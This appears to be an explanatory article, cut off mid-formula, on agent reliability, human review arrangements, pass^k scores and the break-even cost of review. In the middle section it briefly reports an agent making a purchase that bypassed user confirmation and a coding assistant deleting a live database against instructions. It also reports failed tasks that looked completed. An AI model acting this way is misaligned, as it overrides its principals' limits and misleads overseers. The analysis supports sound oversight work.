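# How reliable a tool-using AI agent must be before it acts without human review

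## Agents that act, and the points at which a person can check them

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that read or change something outside it, such as a customer database, a payment system or a web page. In current agents, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next tool. This repeats until the task ends or the agent stops and hands the task back. Firms use agents to write software, answer customers, post invoices and change live computer systems, and each firm has to decide which of these steps a person still checks.

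Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, gives one of the simplest: an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* requires the language model to control the course of the work and not merely reply, which excludes simple chatbots.

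According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a couple of years earlier the public could mostly use AI models only as question-and-answer chatbots. If a chatbot misstates a shop's refund policy, the customer may doubt the answer or ask again, and the shop's records stay the same, whereas an agent that misapplies the policy has paid out money or changed an order before anyone has reviewed its decision. People act on wrong answers too (a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice), but an answer does harm only after somebody acts on it.

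### A refund, step by step

For example, a customer writes to an AI retail support agent that she wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04. The agent calls a lookup tool, which retrieves the order, its delivery status and the price. It checks these against the shop's written policy, under which a customer can return only a delivered order, and only once. It asks her to confirm, then calls a refund tool with the order number, the item and the card to credit.

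*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated shop much like this one, with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools. For review, the important difference is that seven of the tools change the database and eight do not. A lookup is a read, so if the agent opens the wrong order, it can open the right one a second later. The main worry is that it shows somebody data they should not see. The refund is an action, meaning a tool call that changes something outside the agent, such as a record, a balance or the messages in a customer's inbox.

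Ordinary software stops some wrong actions before they happen. In the simulated shop, a call that names a payment method missing from the customer's profile returns an error. Other rules exist only as text that the agent has to read and apply. In the companion airline test, the agent must work out how many bags a passenger pays for, and the booking tool accepts whatever number the agent enters. A human reviewer is there to catch this kind of mistake in judgement.

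An attempt is one complete run of an agent on one task (many papers say trial). Yao and colleagues count an attempt as a success if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. They note that this test is slightly lenient because an agent that issued the right return without waiting for the customer's confirmation would pass despite breaking the policy. They also repeat each task, since the simulated customer's wording and the agent's replies vary between attempts, and report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed.

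### Four arrangements for the same refund

Under full approval, the agent prepares the refund but does not issue it. A member of staff sees the order, the amount and the reason, then approves or rejects the refund.

Under selective approval, the firm writes a rule, and only refunds that meet it wait for a person's approval. The rule might be based on an amount, say $100, or on a type of action, such as any refund to a card other than the one used for the purchase.

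With sample checks, the agent issues every refund immediately and a person reviews some of them later. The reviewer cannot stop a refund, but can estimate how often the agent makes a mistake and try to recover the money from any mistaken refunds in the sample.

Without review, the agent issues the refund and nobody looks at it unless the customer complains, and a customer who received too much has little reason to complain.

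Scales of this kind are much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that firms build in-house, briefly traces this history. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, turned the idea into a general basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate and how far. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay by Feng and colleagues, defines five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm regulator, matches the four arrangements most closely. At its successive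 levels, a person approves every step, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps (such as a payment above a set amount), or only observes.

IMDA's observer level covers both sample checks and no review, since it allows that someone "may" audit the actions afterwards. The two are worth separating, because a firm can estimate its error rate from samples but not without any review. Feng and colleagues build their levels around the user, whom they define as whoever makes the initial request. For a support agent, that is the customer. Her confirmation helps prevent misunderstandings, such as the wrong bottle or the wrong card, but it does nothing to stop a refund that she wants and policy forbids, so the reviewer who matters is someone at the firm.

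Feng and colleagues' main claim does apply here. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so the same agent, with the same model and tools, can run under any of the arrangements. A designer may require a very capable agent to ask before each action, or let a less capable one run alone on simple, well-bounded work.

Selective approval is weaker than the others in one respect, because something has to recognise the cases that need a person. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem when the agent itself does the recognising, because it is hard to determine reliably which actions are consequential. A $100 limit built into the refund tool holds whatever the language model produces, but the agent can misapply an instruction to check with staff about large refunds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two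 relevant failures. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase that bypassed the user's confirmation, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Assistance and automation

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish two settings, which the four arrangements combine in different proportions. In assistance, which they call augmentation, a person reviews and approves the output before it takes effect, while in automation the output is final. They note that coding assistants were widely adopted despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the suggestions and discard the bad ones. When a customer-service agent works without such review, each mistake takes effect. They conclude that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant "yet an unacceptable autonomous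 system".

Full approval counts as assistance. Sample checks and no review both count as automation, no matter how careful the sampling is. Selective approval counts as assistance for refunds above the limit and automation for those below it.

An invented example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds in a week, of which 900 are small and average $40, and 100 are above $100 and average $400. In each group, 5% of the refunds should not go out. The reviewer notices and stops 80% of the wrong refunds they check (the catch rate), and the firm loses the full amount of every wrong refund it pays.

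| Arrangement | Refunds a person looks at | Wrong refunds paid | Money paid wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 1,000, before payment | 10 | $760 |
| Selective approval above $100 | 100, before payment | 46 | $2,200 |
| Sample checks | 100, after payment | 50, of which a reviewer later finds about 4 | $3,800, less anything recovered |
| No review | none | 50 | $3,800 |

The agent's error rate is 5% in every row. Selective approval stops only four of the 50 wrong refunds, but those four account for over 40% of the money at risk, and the firm does a tenth of the reviewing. The sample takes the same reviewing time and stops no wrong refunds, but it gives the firm an estimate of the error rate. Without that estimate, the firm has no grounds for thinking that 5% is the right figure. The 80% catch rate is probably the least certain number in the table, since a person who approves a thousand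 refunds a week, nearly all of them fine, may stop reading them closely.

The table also leaves out wrong refusals. An approval step covers only the actions that the agent proposes, which don't include refusals. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that her order does not qualify for a refund, no refund enters the queue and no staff member learns of the mistake, even if every action needs approval. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and denies the identical request on the other two. Approval can stop the wrong payments such an agent proposes, but someone has to review closed conversations to find the wrong denials. Sample checks are therefore useful alongside approval, and not only as a looser substitute for it.

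### Severity and reversibility

A count of errors treats a refund that is $2 too high and a refund of someone else's order to a stranger's card as the same event. Risk assessment has long multiplied the chance of a failure by its severity, and IMDA defines the risk of an agent in the same way, as a function of likelihood and impact. Rabanser and colleagues make the calculation explicit for agents. They define a safety score as

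1 − P(violation) × E(severity given a violation),

where a violation is a breach of a stated constraint, such as charging the correct amount or verifying the customer's identity, and severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits low-severity violations on 10% of tasks scores 0.975. So does one that commits high-severity violations on 2.5% of tasks. Most shops would not be indifferent between the two. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average for a related reason: an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

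They applied the score to 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The most common violations across the models were incorrect charges and refunds. The newest models broke the constraints much less often than older ones, and high-severity violations were rare. Because the task set is small and a language model did the judging, the pattern is more trustworthy than any exact rate.

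An error rate also does not measure reversibility. An action is reversible to the extent that the firm can restore the earlier state at a reasonable cost once it discovers an error. A wrong delivery address is easy to correct until the parcel leaves the warehouse. IMDA counts payments, permanent deletion of data and sent messages as irreversible, and recommends human approval before such actions. A refund is perhaps a borderline case, since a shop can ask for the money back but cannot count on getting it. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it has write access, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. For high-risk tools, it advises pausing or escalating to a person.

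Sample checks are also more useful when staff can undo the agent's actions. Staff who find a run of bad address changes on Friday can go back and correct that week's errors, but with payments they cannot undo, they can only try to prevent more errors the next week.

### The question a firm has to answer

Requiring approval for every action would be the safe default if people had unlimited time. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, and usage data suggest that people oversee agents less closely as tasks become more complex. Anthropic classified about a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because step-by-step approval gets harder to sustain as the number of steps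 rises. Over the whole sample, 73% of calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures rely on Claude's classifications and cover one provider, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. Agents that handle refunds would probably make a larger share of irreversible calls.

Firms do move actions from closer to looser review, but published guidance is vague about when they should. OpenAI says that high-stakes actions, such as large refunds and payments, need human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but gives no figure for that confidence. IMDA asks organisations to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Feng and colleagues come closest to giving a procedure. They propose running the agent on test tasks with no human involvement, comparing its success rate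 with a threshold T, and adding involvement step by step until the agent reaches T. The least involvement needed to reach T determines the agent's autonomy level. They leave the value of T to whoever runs the test.

The remaining question is what success rate, shown by what evidence, justifies moving an action from one review arrangement to the next. A firm has to answer this separately for each action. The same support agent might read orders freely, change addresses under sample checks and issue refunds above $100 only with approval. The evidence matters as much as the rate, because 19 correct refunds out of 20 and 1,900 out of 2,000 are both 95%, but the larger sample is much stronger evidence of how reliable the agent is.

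## What repeated-trial scores say about errors in production

Much of the public evidence on agent reliability comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with known correct outcomes. Researchers who run an agent several times on each task can calculate three scores from the same attempts: pass^1, pass@k and pass^k. These scores can differ widely for a single agent, and a firm that uses the wrong one to estimate its future error rate can be off by a factor of five or more.

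### Three scores from the same attempts

pass^1 is the average success rate over single attempts. If an agent succeeds on c of its n attempts at a task, its success rate on that task is c/n, and pass^1 is the average of c/n over all tasks.

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, averaged over tasks. It comes from research on code generation, where software tests can check every attempt. A programmer can generate ten candidate programs, discard the nine that fail and keep the one that works, so a single success is enough. A support agent gets no such second chance, because its first refund is the one the customer receives. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, for work like customer service.

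At k = 1, pass^k and pass@k are the same number. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Yao and colleagues estimate them as follows:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so C(c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 6 of 8 attempts at a task. The 8 attempts form 28 pairs, and 15 of them contain two successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 0.96.

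Both estimators are unbiased, so over many repetitions they average out to the true value. The more obvious way to estimate the chance that all k attempts succeed is to raise the observed success rate to the power k. For this task that gives 0.75², or 0.56, but on average the result is too high. If the agent's true success rate on the task is p, the squared observed rate averages p² + p(1 − p)/n, and the excess shrinks only as researchers add attempts. The unbiased estimator, however, gives zero whenever the number of successes, c, is smaller than k. At k = 8, an agent with 6 successes in 8 attempts scores zero, the same as an agent with none.

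### Two agents that each fail one customer in ten

Two support agents could both average 90% on the same large set of tasks but fail in different ways. A predictable agent would always pass the same 90% of the tasks and always fail the other 10%, perhaps because it misreads one clause of the returns policy. An erratic agent would have a 90% chance of passing any task on any attempt.

| | Predictable agent | Erratic agent |
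|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | almost 1 |
| Customers failed, out of 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of success on a case it passed last time | 1 | 0.90 |
| Chance of success on a case it failed last time | 0 | 0.90 |

The erratic agent serves 10% of customers badly, the same share as the predictable agent. Its pass^8 of 0.43 does not mean that it serves 57% badly, because pass^8 measures whether the agent succeeds on all eight attempts at the same case, and each customer's case gets only one attempt in production.

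pass^8 does put limits on the share of customers an agent fails, but the limits are wide. It can never be higher than pass^1, and if attempts are independent it can never be lower than pass^1 raised to the eighth power. An agent with a pass^8 of 0.43 may therefore have a pass^1 anywhere from 0.43 to 0.90, and may fail anything from 10% to 57% of its customers. The tempting reading is right only at one extreme, where the agent always passes 43% of tasks and always fails the rest. The best agent that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024 had a pass^1 of about 61% in the simulated shop and a pass^8 below 25%. It failed about 39% of its simulated customers, and nothing like 75%.

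pass^1 is the score to start from when estimating how many customers an agent will fail, but it has a weakness too. A benchmark counts each task once, while a firm's customers bring some requests far more often than others. If the clause that the predictable agent misreads comes up in 30% of real conversations, the agent fails 30% of customers. If it comes up in 1%, the agent fails 1%. The erratic agent fails 10% whatever the mix. So the more an agent's failures depend on the type of task, the less a benchmark average says about production, unless the firm reweights the tasks to match its own traffic.

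### When every attempt has to succeed

pass^k is the right quantity when somebody really does need k successes in a row on the same task. One example is a job that repeats. Suppose an agent matches a shop's takings against its bank statement on each of the 20 working days in a month. If the erratic agent does the job, the chance of a month without an error is 0.9^20, or 12%. If the predictable agent does it, the chance is 90%, and in the remaining 10% of shops the agent fails on the first day and every day after, so somebody will probably notice within the week. Averaged over many shops, both agents get two days in 20 wrong. Which agent is better depends on whether the firm pays for each wrong day or for each month that contains one.

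The other example is a batch in which every item must be right, such as a payment file that a bank rejects entirely if one line is wrong. Pass^k applies here only if the items are near-copies of the same task. For eight timesheets in one format, the predictable agent has a 90% chance of getting the whole batch right and the erratic agent has a 43% chance. If the eight items are unrelated tasks picked at random, both agents have a 0.9^8, or 43%, chance, because each new item gives the predictable agent another one-in-ten chance of meeting a task it cannot do. For a mixed batch, a firm should therefore estimate the chance of success by raising pass^1 to the power of the batch size instead of using pass^k.

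In ordinary one-off work, comparing pass^k with pass^1 is still useful because it shows whether past success on a case predicts the next result. The chance that an agent succeeds on a task, given that it succeeded last time, is pass^2 divided by pass^1. For the erratic agent this is 0.81/0.90, or 0.90, the same as its overall success rate, so the earlier success doesn't help predict the next result. For the predictable agent it is 0.90/0.90, or 1. Pass^2 minus the square of pass^1 equals the variance of the success rate across tasks, which measures how unevenly the failures are spread. This variance is 0.09 for the predictable agent and zero for the erratic one.

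A firm can remove most of the predictable agent's errors by testing it on each type of case and giving staff the types it fails. No amount of testing will show the firm which of the erratic agent's cases to review. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that, among models of equal accuracy, developers can debug and put guardrails around failures that fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks. If staff or software can detect and undo a failure, however, the erratic agent will usually succeed on a second attempt, while the predictable agent will repeat its mistake.

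### Repeated scores for current models

Real agents fall between these two extremes, and a benchmark with many attempts per task can show where. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox-Bench, which has 507 tasks modelled on business support work in online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, internal IT support at a digital bank, and IT and staff support at a consultancy. As in τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows a written policy and changes records through tools. An attempt passes only if the final database exactly matches the expected one. For 30 tasks, the agent's last message must also meet a stated requirement.

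Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, for a total of 10,140 attempts per model, and restored the database before each attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best average, with a pass^1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. The table gives the counts for six of the models, and its last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | pass^1 | Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | Tasks never passed | Share of its failures that fall on tasks it never passed |
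|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 (16.2%) | 67 | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 | 22% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are a real example of the imagined pair. Both fail about a third of attempts, and the gap between their averages is within the margin of error. But Opus 5 has nearly twice as many tasks that it passes on every attempt, while GPT-5.4 has more that it passes at least once (462 against 401). GPT-6 Astra is more like Opus 5 than like the older OpenAI models, ranking fifth on pass^1 and second on pass^20.

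If every task had been equally hard for Opus 5, its pass^20 would have been 0.665^20, or about 0.03%. The actual figure is much higher because most of its failures fall on the 106 tasks it never gets right. The published counts also imply that after Opus 5 has passed a task once, it passes the next attempt at least 88% of the time, compared with 66.5% for a task with no earlier result. This pattern of failures is more useful than GPT-5.4's to a firm that can recognise the hard types of case, but the two models would fail about the same number of customers if either handled every case.

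The published pass^20 column seems to mix two methods. Li and colleagues say they raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, because the unbiased estimator gives zero to any task with even one failure and so distinguishes poorly between weak models. For GPT-5.4 that method gives 30.62%, while the strict share of tasks passed 20 times out of 20 is 25.2%. But the figure for Opus 5 is exactly 241 out of 507, which is the strict share. The counts in the table avoid this problem, and they put Opus 5 slightly ahead of Astra and both far ahead of the rest.

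Many of the failures looked like completed tasks. Li and colleagues found that in 81% of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, the agent had changed at least one record and closed the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. A firm that counts closed conversations as successes would miss most errors of this kind and estimate a pass^1 much higher than the true one.

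A firm should not assume that its own agent would score at these levels. The tasks are synthetic reconstructions of private support cases, and Li and colleagues do not claim that they represent enterprise work in general. The simulated customer is always cooperative and never changes its mind. On 477 of the tasks, an agent can still pass if it updates the records correctly but tells the customer something false.

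Faults in the test itself also affect the score more as k grows. Li and colleagues count failures of the model provider's service as failed attempts. When they checked the simulated customer, automatic judges flagged 6.3% of its follow-up messages as unsupported or contradictory, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they sampled. If just 1% of attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, a perfect agent gets a pass^1 of 99% and a pass^20 of about 82%. Part of any gap between the two scores may therefore come from faults in the test.

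### Consistency and the customer's wording

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency more directly. They ran each of their 15 models five times on each of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks and on each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that need web browsing and file handling. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 for a three-to-two split. A model's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over tasks.

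On this scale the predictable agent scores 1. The erratic agent's true score is 0.64, but it would average about 0.71 over five runs, because a small number of runs understates the variation on average. Even an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 over five runs. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so outcome consistency means little without pass^1.

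Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a web summary of the results, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. Some of the effect may also arise because weak models fail many tasks on every run, which raises their consistency scores. Rabanser and colleagues observe that some models score higher for consistency on harder GAIA tasks for this reason.

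In the same study, an agent tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. That matters little to a customer who gets the right refund, but it makes it harder for a reviewer to check the work against an expected sequence. The 2026 conference paper corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so it matters which version a consistency figure comes from.

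Real customers do not repeat a request word for word, so the study also tested rephrasing. The researchers had a language model write five paraphrases of each task, then divided an agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording, with a cap at 1. Sensitivity to wording varied widely between models. Most of the strongest models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because the tasks are structured differently. An airline agent has only a few valid tool calls, so it often makes the right one even after slightly misreading a request. On an open web search, a slight misreading can lead the agent to take very different steps. By contrast, most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

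The airline result is moderately reassuring for a support agent with a short list of tools, although it comes from only 26 tasks. An agent doing open-ended research could do noticeably worse in production than in repeated trials with fixed wording.

### Whether attempts are independent

The formula that gives the erratic agent a pass^8 of 0.43 treats its eight attempts as independent, like tosses of a weighted coin. Li and colleagues state this assumption when they define pass^k for a task, and they try to make it true by preventing each attempt from seeing the records or side effects of the others. Cases in production aren't guaranteed to be independent. Thousands of them share one model, one policy document and one set of tools, so an outdated rule or a faulty software update can cause errors in many of them at once.

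An agent might get everything right on 90% of days and everything wrong on the other 10%, with the bad days falling at random. Its average success rate would be 90%. If researchers run eight attempts in one afternoon, there is a 90% chance that all eight succeed, and the agent looks predictable. If they run one attempt a day for eight days, the chance falls to 43%. A firm that plans to rely on an agent for months should therefore prefer repeated trials spread over time.

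Researchers also run their trials at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random a language model's choice of words is. Yao and colleagues set it to zero for the agent and to 1 for the simulated customer. Li and colleagues set it to 1 for most of the agents and to 0.3 for the customer. Rabanser and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so runs differ mainly because of small computational effects, such as rounding errors that depend on how busy the server is. They warn that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Comparing pass^8 scores from different benchmarks is therefore risky, even for the same model.

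In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) investigated why an agent's results vary between attempts at the same task. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. The researchers then removed the randomness in word choice from three smaller models. Two became more reliable and one became less so, and for all three, pass^3 (the rate of success on all three attempts) remained well below pass^1 (the rate on a single attempt). Randomness in word choice is evidently only part of the cause.

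Another of their experiments came closer to production conditions by making cosmetic changes to the computer's environment that were irrelevant to the task. The pass^3 of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61% to 56%, and that of the GPT-5 agent from 45% to 42%, though only the drop for Claude was statistically significant. Repeated trials in a frozen environment may therefore overstate how often an agent will succeed k times in a row on live systems, where such details change all the time.

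In the other experiment, the researchers rewrote the task instructions to spell out what counted as success. The GPT-5 agent's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%, and Claude's from 61% to 67%. Some behaviour that looks erratic is therefore an agent choosing between reasonable readings of a vague request when the test accepts only one. Firms can reduce this problem by clarifying the policies and instructions they write for their agents. The gain is probably an upper estimate, because the researchers took the clarifications from the scripts that graded the tasks, which firms don't have for their real cases.

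### Steps within an attempt, and longer tasks

Pass^k is easy to confuse with the chance of finishing a multi-step task, which is also calculated by raising a success rate to a power. If a task takes ten steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step spoils the result, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. For 20 steps it is about 0.82. To finish 99% of ten-step tasks correctly, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

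This compounding happens within one attempt, so pass^1 already includes it. A firm that measures a pass^1 of 90% on ten-step refunds would count the same errors twice if it compounded them over the steps again. pass^k compounds over whole attempts. If mistakes occur independently at each step, the ten-step agent's pass^8 covers 80 steps and comes to 0.99^80, or about 0.45.

The step calculation is rough because real agents recover from some mistakes. In Thinkingbox-Bench, Claude Opus 5 averaged about ten tool calls and 1.7 tool errors per attempt, yet it passed two attempts in three. In 96% of its failed attempts, it left a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup uncorrected. That percentage probably overstates the role of tool errors, since Li and colleagues gave each failure one label and checked for this type first. Even so, a firm may reduce failures more by improving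 how its agent handles errors, for example through clearer error messages, than by trying to make every step perfect.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, which is the idea behind the time horizons reported by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR records how long skilled people need for each task, fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to that time, and finds the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. It also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the agent must succeed more often.

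An agent's time horizon can shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles. It would reach an 80% success rate, or odds of four to one, on tasks of 30 minutes. It would reach 90%, or nine to one, at about 13 minutes, and 99% at a little over one minute. A firm that hears that an agent can do two-hour tasks therefore needs to ask at what success rate.

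A horizon is an average over different tasks of similar length, and pass^1 also averages over different tasks. An agent with an 80% horizon of 30 minutes might solve four in five such tasks every time and always fail the rest, or it might solve each task 80% of the time. A firm that wants to hand over one particular 30-minute job every day cannot tell from the horizon how reliably the agent would do it, and would have to run that job repeatedly to find out.

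## How to work out the reliability a task needs

Repeated trials let a firm estimate how often its agent makes errors. To decide whether a person should check the work, the firm also needs to know how much the errors and the checking cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement on AI safety research, advises developers to use data on an agent's demonstrated performance when deciding whether to relax approval requirements. If the firm can put a price on an action's errors, a short calculation gives the reliability the agent needs.

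### The break-even error rate

Let e be the agent's error rate, the share of its proposed actions that are wrong. Let L be the loss from a wrong action that nobody stops, c the cost of one review, d the reviewer's catch rate, and f the cost of fixing an error the reviewer has caught, such as the staff time to prepare the refund again.

Without review, the firm loses eL per action on average. With review, it pays c every time. It also pays f for each wrong action the reviewer catches and L for each one the reviewer misses, so the average cost per action is

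c + e(df + (1 − d)L).

Review pays when this is less than eL. Subtracting one from the other leaves c < ed(L − f), so review pays when

e > c / (d(L − f)).

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. One minus that rate is the reliability an agent needs before acting without review makes sense.

Suppose a $40 refund costs $2 to review and $5 to fix if it is wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. The break-even error rate is 2 / (0.8 × 35), or about 7.1%, so an agent that gets more than 93% of such refunds right can issue them without review. A wrong wire transfer, a bank payment that is hard to recall, might lose the firm $20,000. If a wire costs $15 to review and $50 to fix, the break-even error rate is 15 / (0.8 × 19,950), or about 0.094%. The agent would need to get 99.91% of wires right, or roughly one wrong wire in 1,060.

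The invented shop pays 900 small refunds and 100 large ones a week, and 5% of each are wrong. The small refunds average $40, and their 5% error rate is below the break-even rate. At the same costs as before, reviewing them would cost $1,800 and save $1,260. The large refunds average $400, so their break-even rate is 0.6%, and reviewing them would cost $200 and save $1,580. The shop's cheapest option is therefore selective approval, with review of only the large refunds.

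A benchmark's pass^1 does not give e directly, because pass^1 also counts wrong refusals as failures, and those never reach an approval queue. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 conversations, 12 by wrongly refusing a refund and 8 by paying the wrong one. If it proposed 50 refunds across all 100 conversations, e is 8/50, or 16%.

### The reject option

The idea behind the formula comes from research on machines that read printed characters. When such a machine cannot identify a character with confidence, its designer has to choose between letting it guess and having it reject the character. Chow (1957) treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes an optimum rejection rule and the general relation between the error and rejection rates.

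If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs c, the system should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers if it is more than 80% sure. It makes the same decision whether it is 88% or 96% sure. For the same reason, a firm does not need to know its agent's exact error rate, only whether it is above or below the break-even rate.

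If L is 1, f is zero and the reviewer catches every error, the break-even formula reduces to Chow's rule. The formula also accounts for errors the reviewer misses and the cost of repairing those the reviewer catches. Chow's rule applies to individual cases, but a firm that knows only its agent's average error rate on a type of action can only review all actions of that type or none.

Costs can also vary by case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rejection cost as a function of the case itself. A firm can do something similar with refunds, because it knows each amount in advance. Solving the formula for L gives the amount above which review pays:

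L = f + c / (de).

With the refund costs above, an agent with a 5% error rate should get human approval for refunds over $55. At a 2% error rate the limit rises to $130, and at 1% to $255. These limits assume that the agent is equally accurate on small and large refunds, which a firm should check.

### Which input moves the answer most

The table changes one input at a time in each of the two cases.

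| Change | Break-even rate for the refund | Break-even rate for the wire |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 0.094% |
| Loss doubles | 3.3% | 0.047% |
| Review cost doubles | 14.3% | 0.188% |
| Catch rate halves, to 0.4 | 14.3% | 0.188% |
| Fixing cost doubles | 8.3% | 0.094% |

Loss, review cost and catch rate have about the same effect when each changes by the same proportion, but loss varies far more in practice. Between the refund and the wire, L − f grows 570-fold and the cost of a review grows 7.5-fold, so the break-even rate falls by a factor of 76. A firm with limited time to estimate its inputs should spend most of it on L.

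A reviewer who catches fewer errors raises the break-even rate because the firm gets less for its money, but the agent's errors are as harmful as before. The firm may therefore need a different control or have to leave the work with staff. An 80% catch rate may also be optimistic. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and reviewers tend to miss more as errors become rare.

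A firm can often reach its target more cheaply by lowering L, the loss from a mistake, than by improving the agent. If the payment software refuses any unreviewed wire above $1,000, the firm can lose at most $1,000 on one unreviewed wire, and the break-even rate rises to 2.0%. The agent then needs to be 98% reliable instead of 99.91%. Larger wires still go to a person. The software also has to cap the day's total, because an agent that repeats a mistake can lose $20,000 in 20 payments of $1,000.

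An undo window is a period in which the firm can still cancel an action. Suppose the software holds each wire for an hour before sending it, and an automatic comparison with the invoices catches three-quarters of the wrong wires, at a cost of $50 each. The average loss from a wrong wire falls to about $5,040, and the break-even rate rises to 0.38%. The hold helps only if a person or software checks the wires during that hour. The gain would also differ if the comparison and the human reviewer tended to catch the same mistakes, because the reviewer would then catch a smaller share of those left.

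### When unreviewed errors feed later actions

The formula treats every error as a separate loss, but one error can cause others. If an agent records one returned bottle as two, it may later refund two, restock two and tell the customer she returned two. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how errors enter long agent tasks, distinguishes this from the greater chance of error in any longer run. Contamination occurs when the agent keeps a wrong record and uses it again, and a cascade occurs when one error influences several later events.

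Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, build this into a simple cost model. If the agent takes a share a of its actions without review, the expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

Here c is again the cost of a review, and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, or eL in the notation above. β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When β is zero, the cost changes in a straight line as a rises, so the cheapest choice is always one of the extremes: review everything if h exceeds c, and otherwise review nothing. When β is positive, the cost curves upwards, and the cheapest share can lie in between, at

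a* = (c − h) / (2βh).

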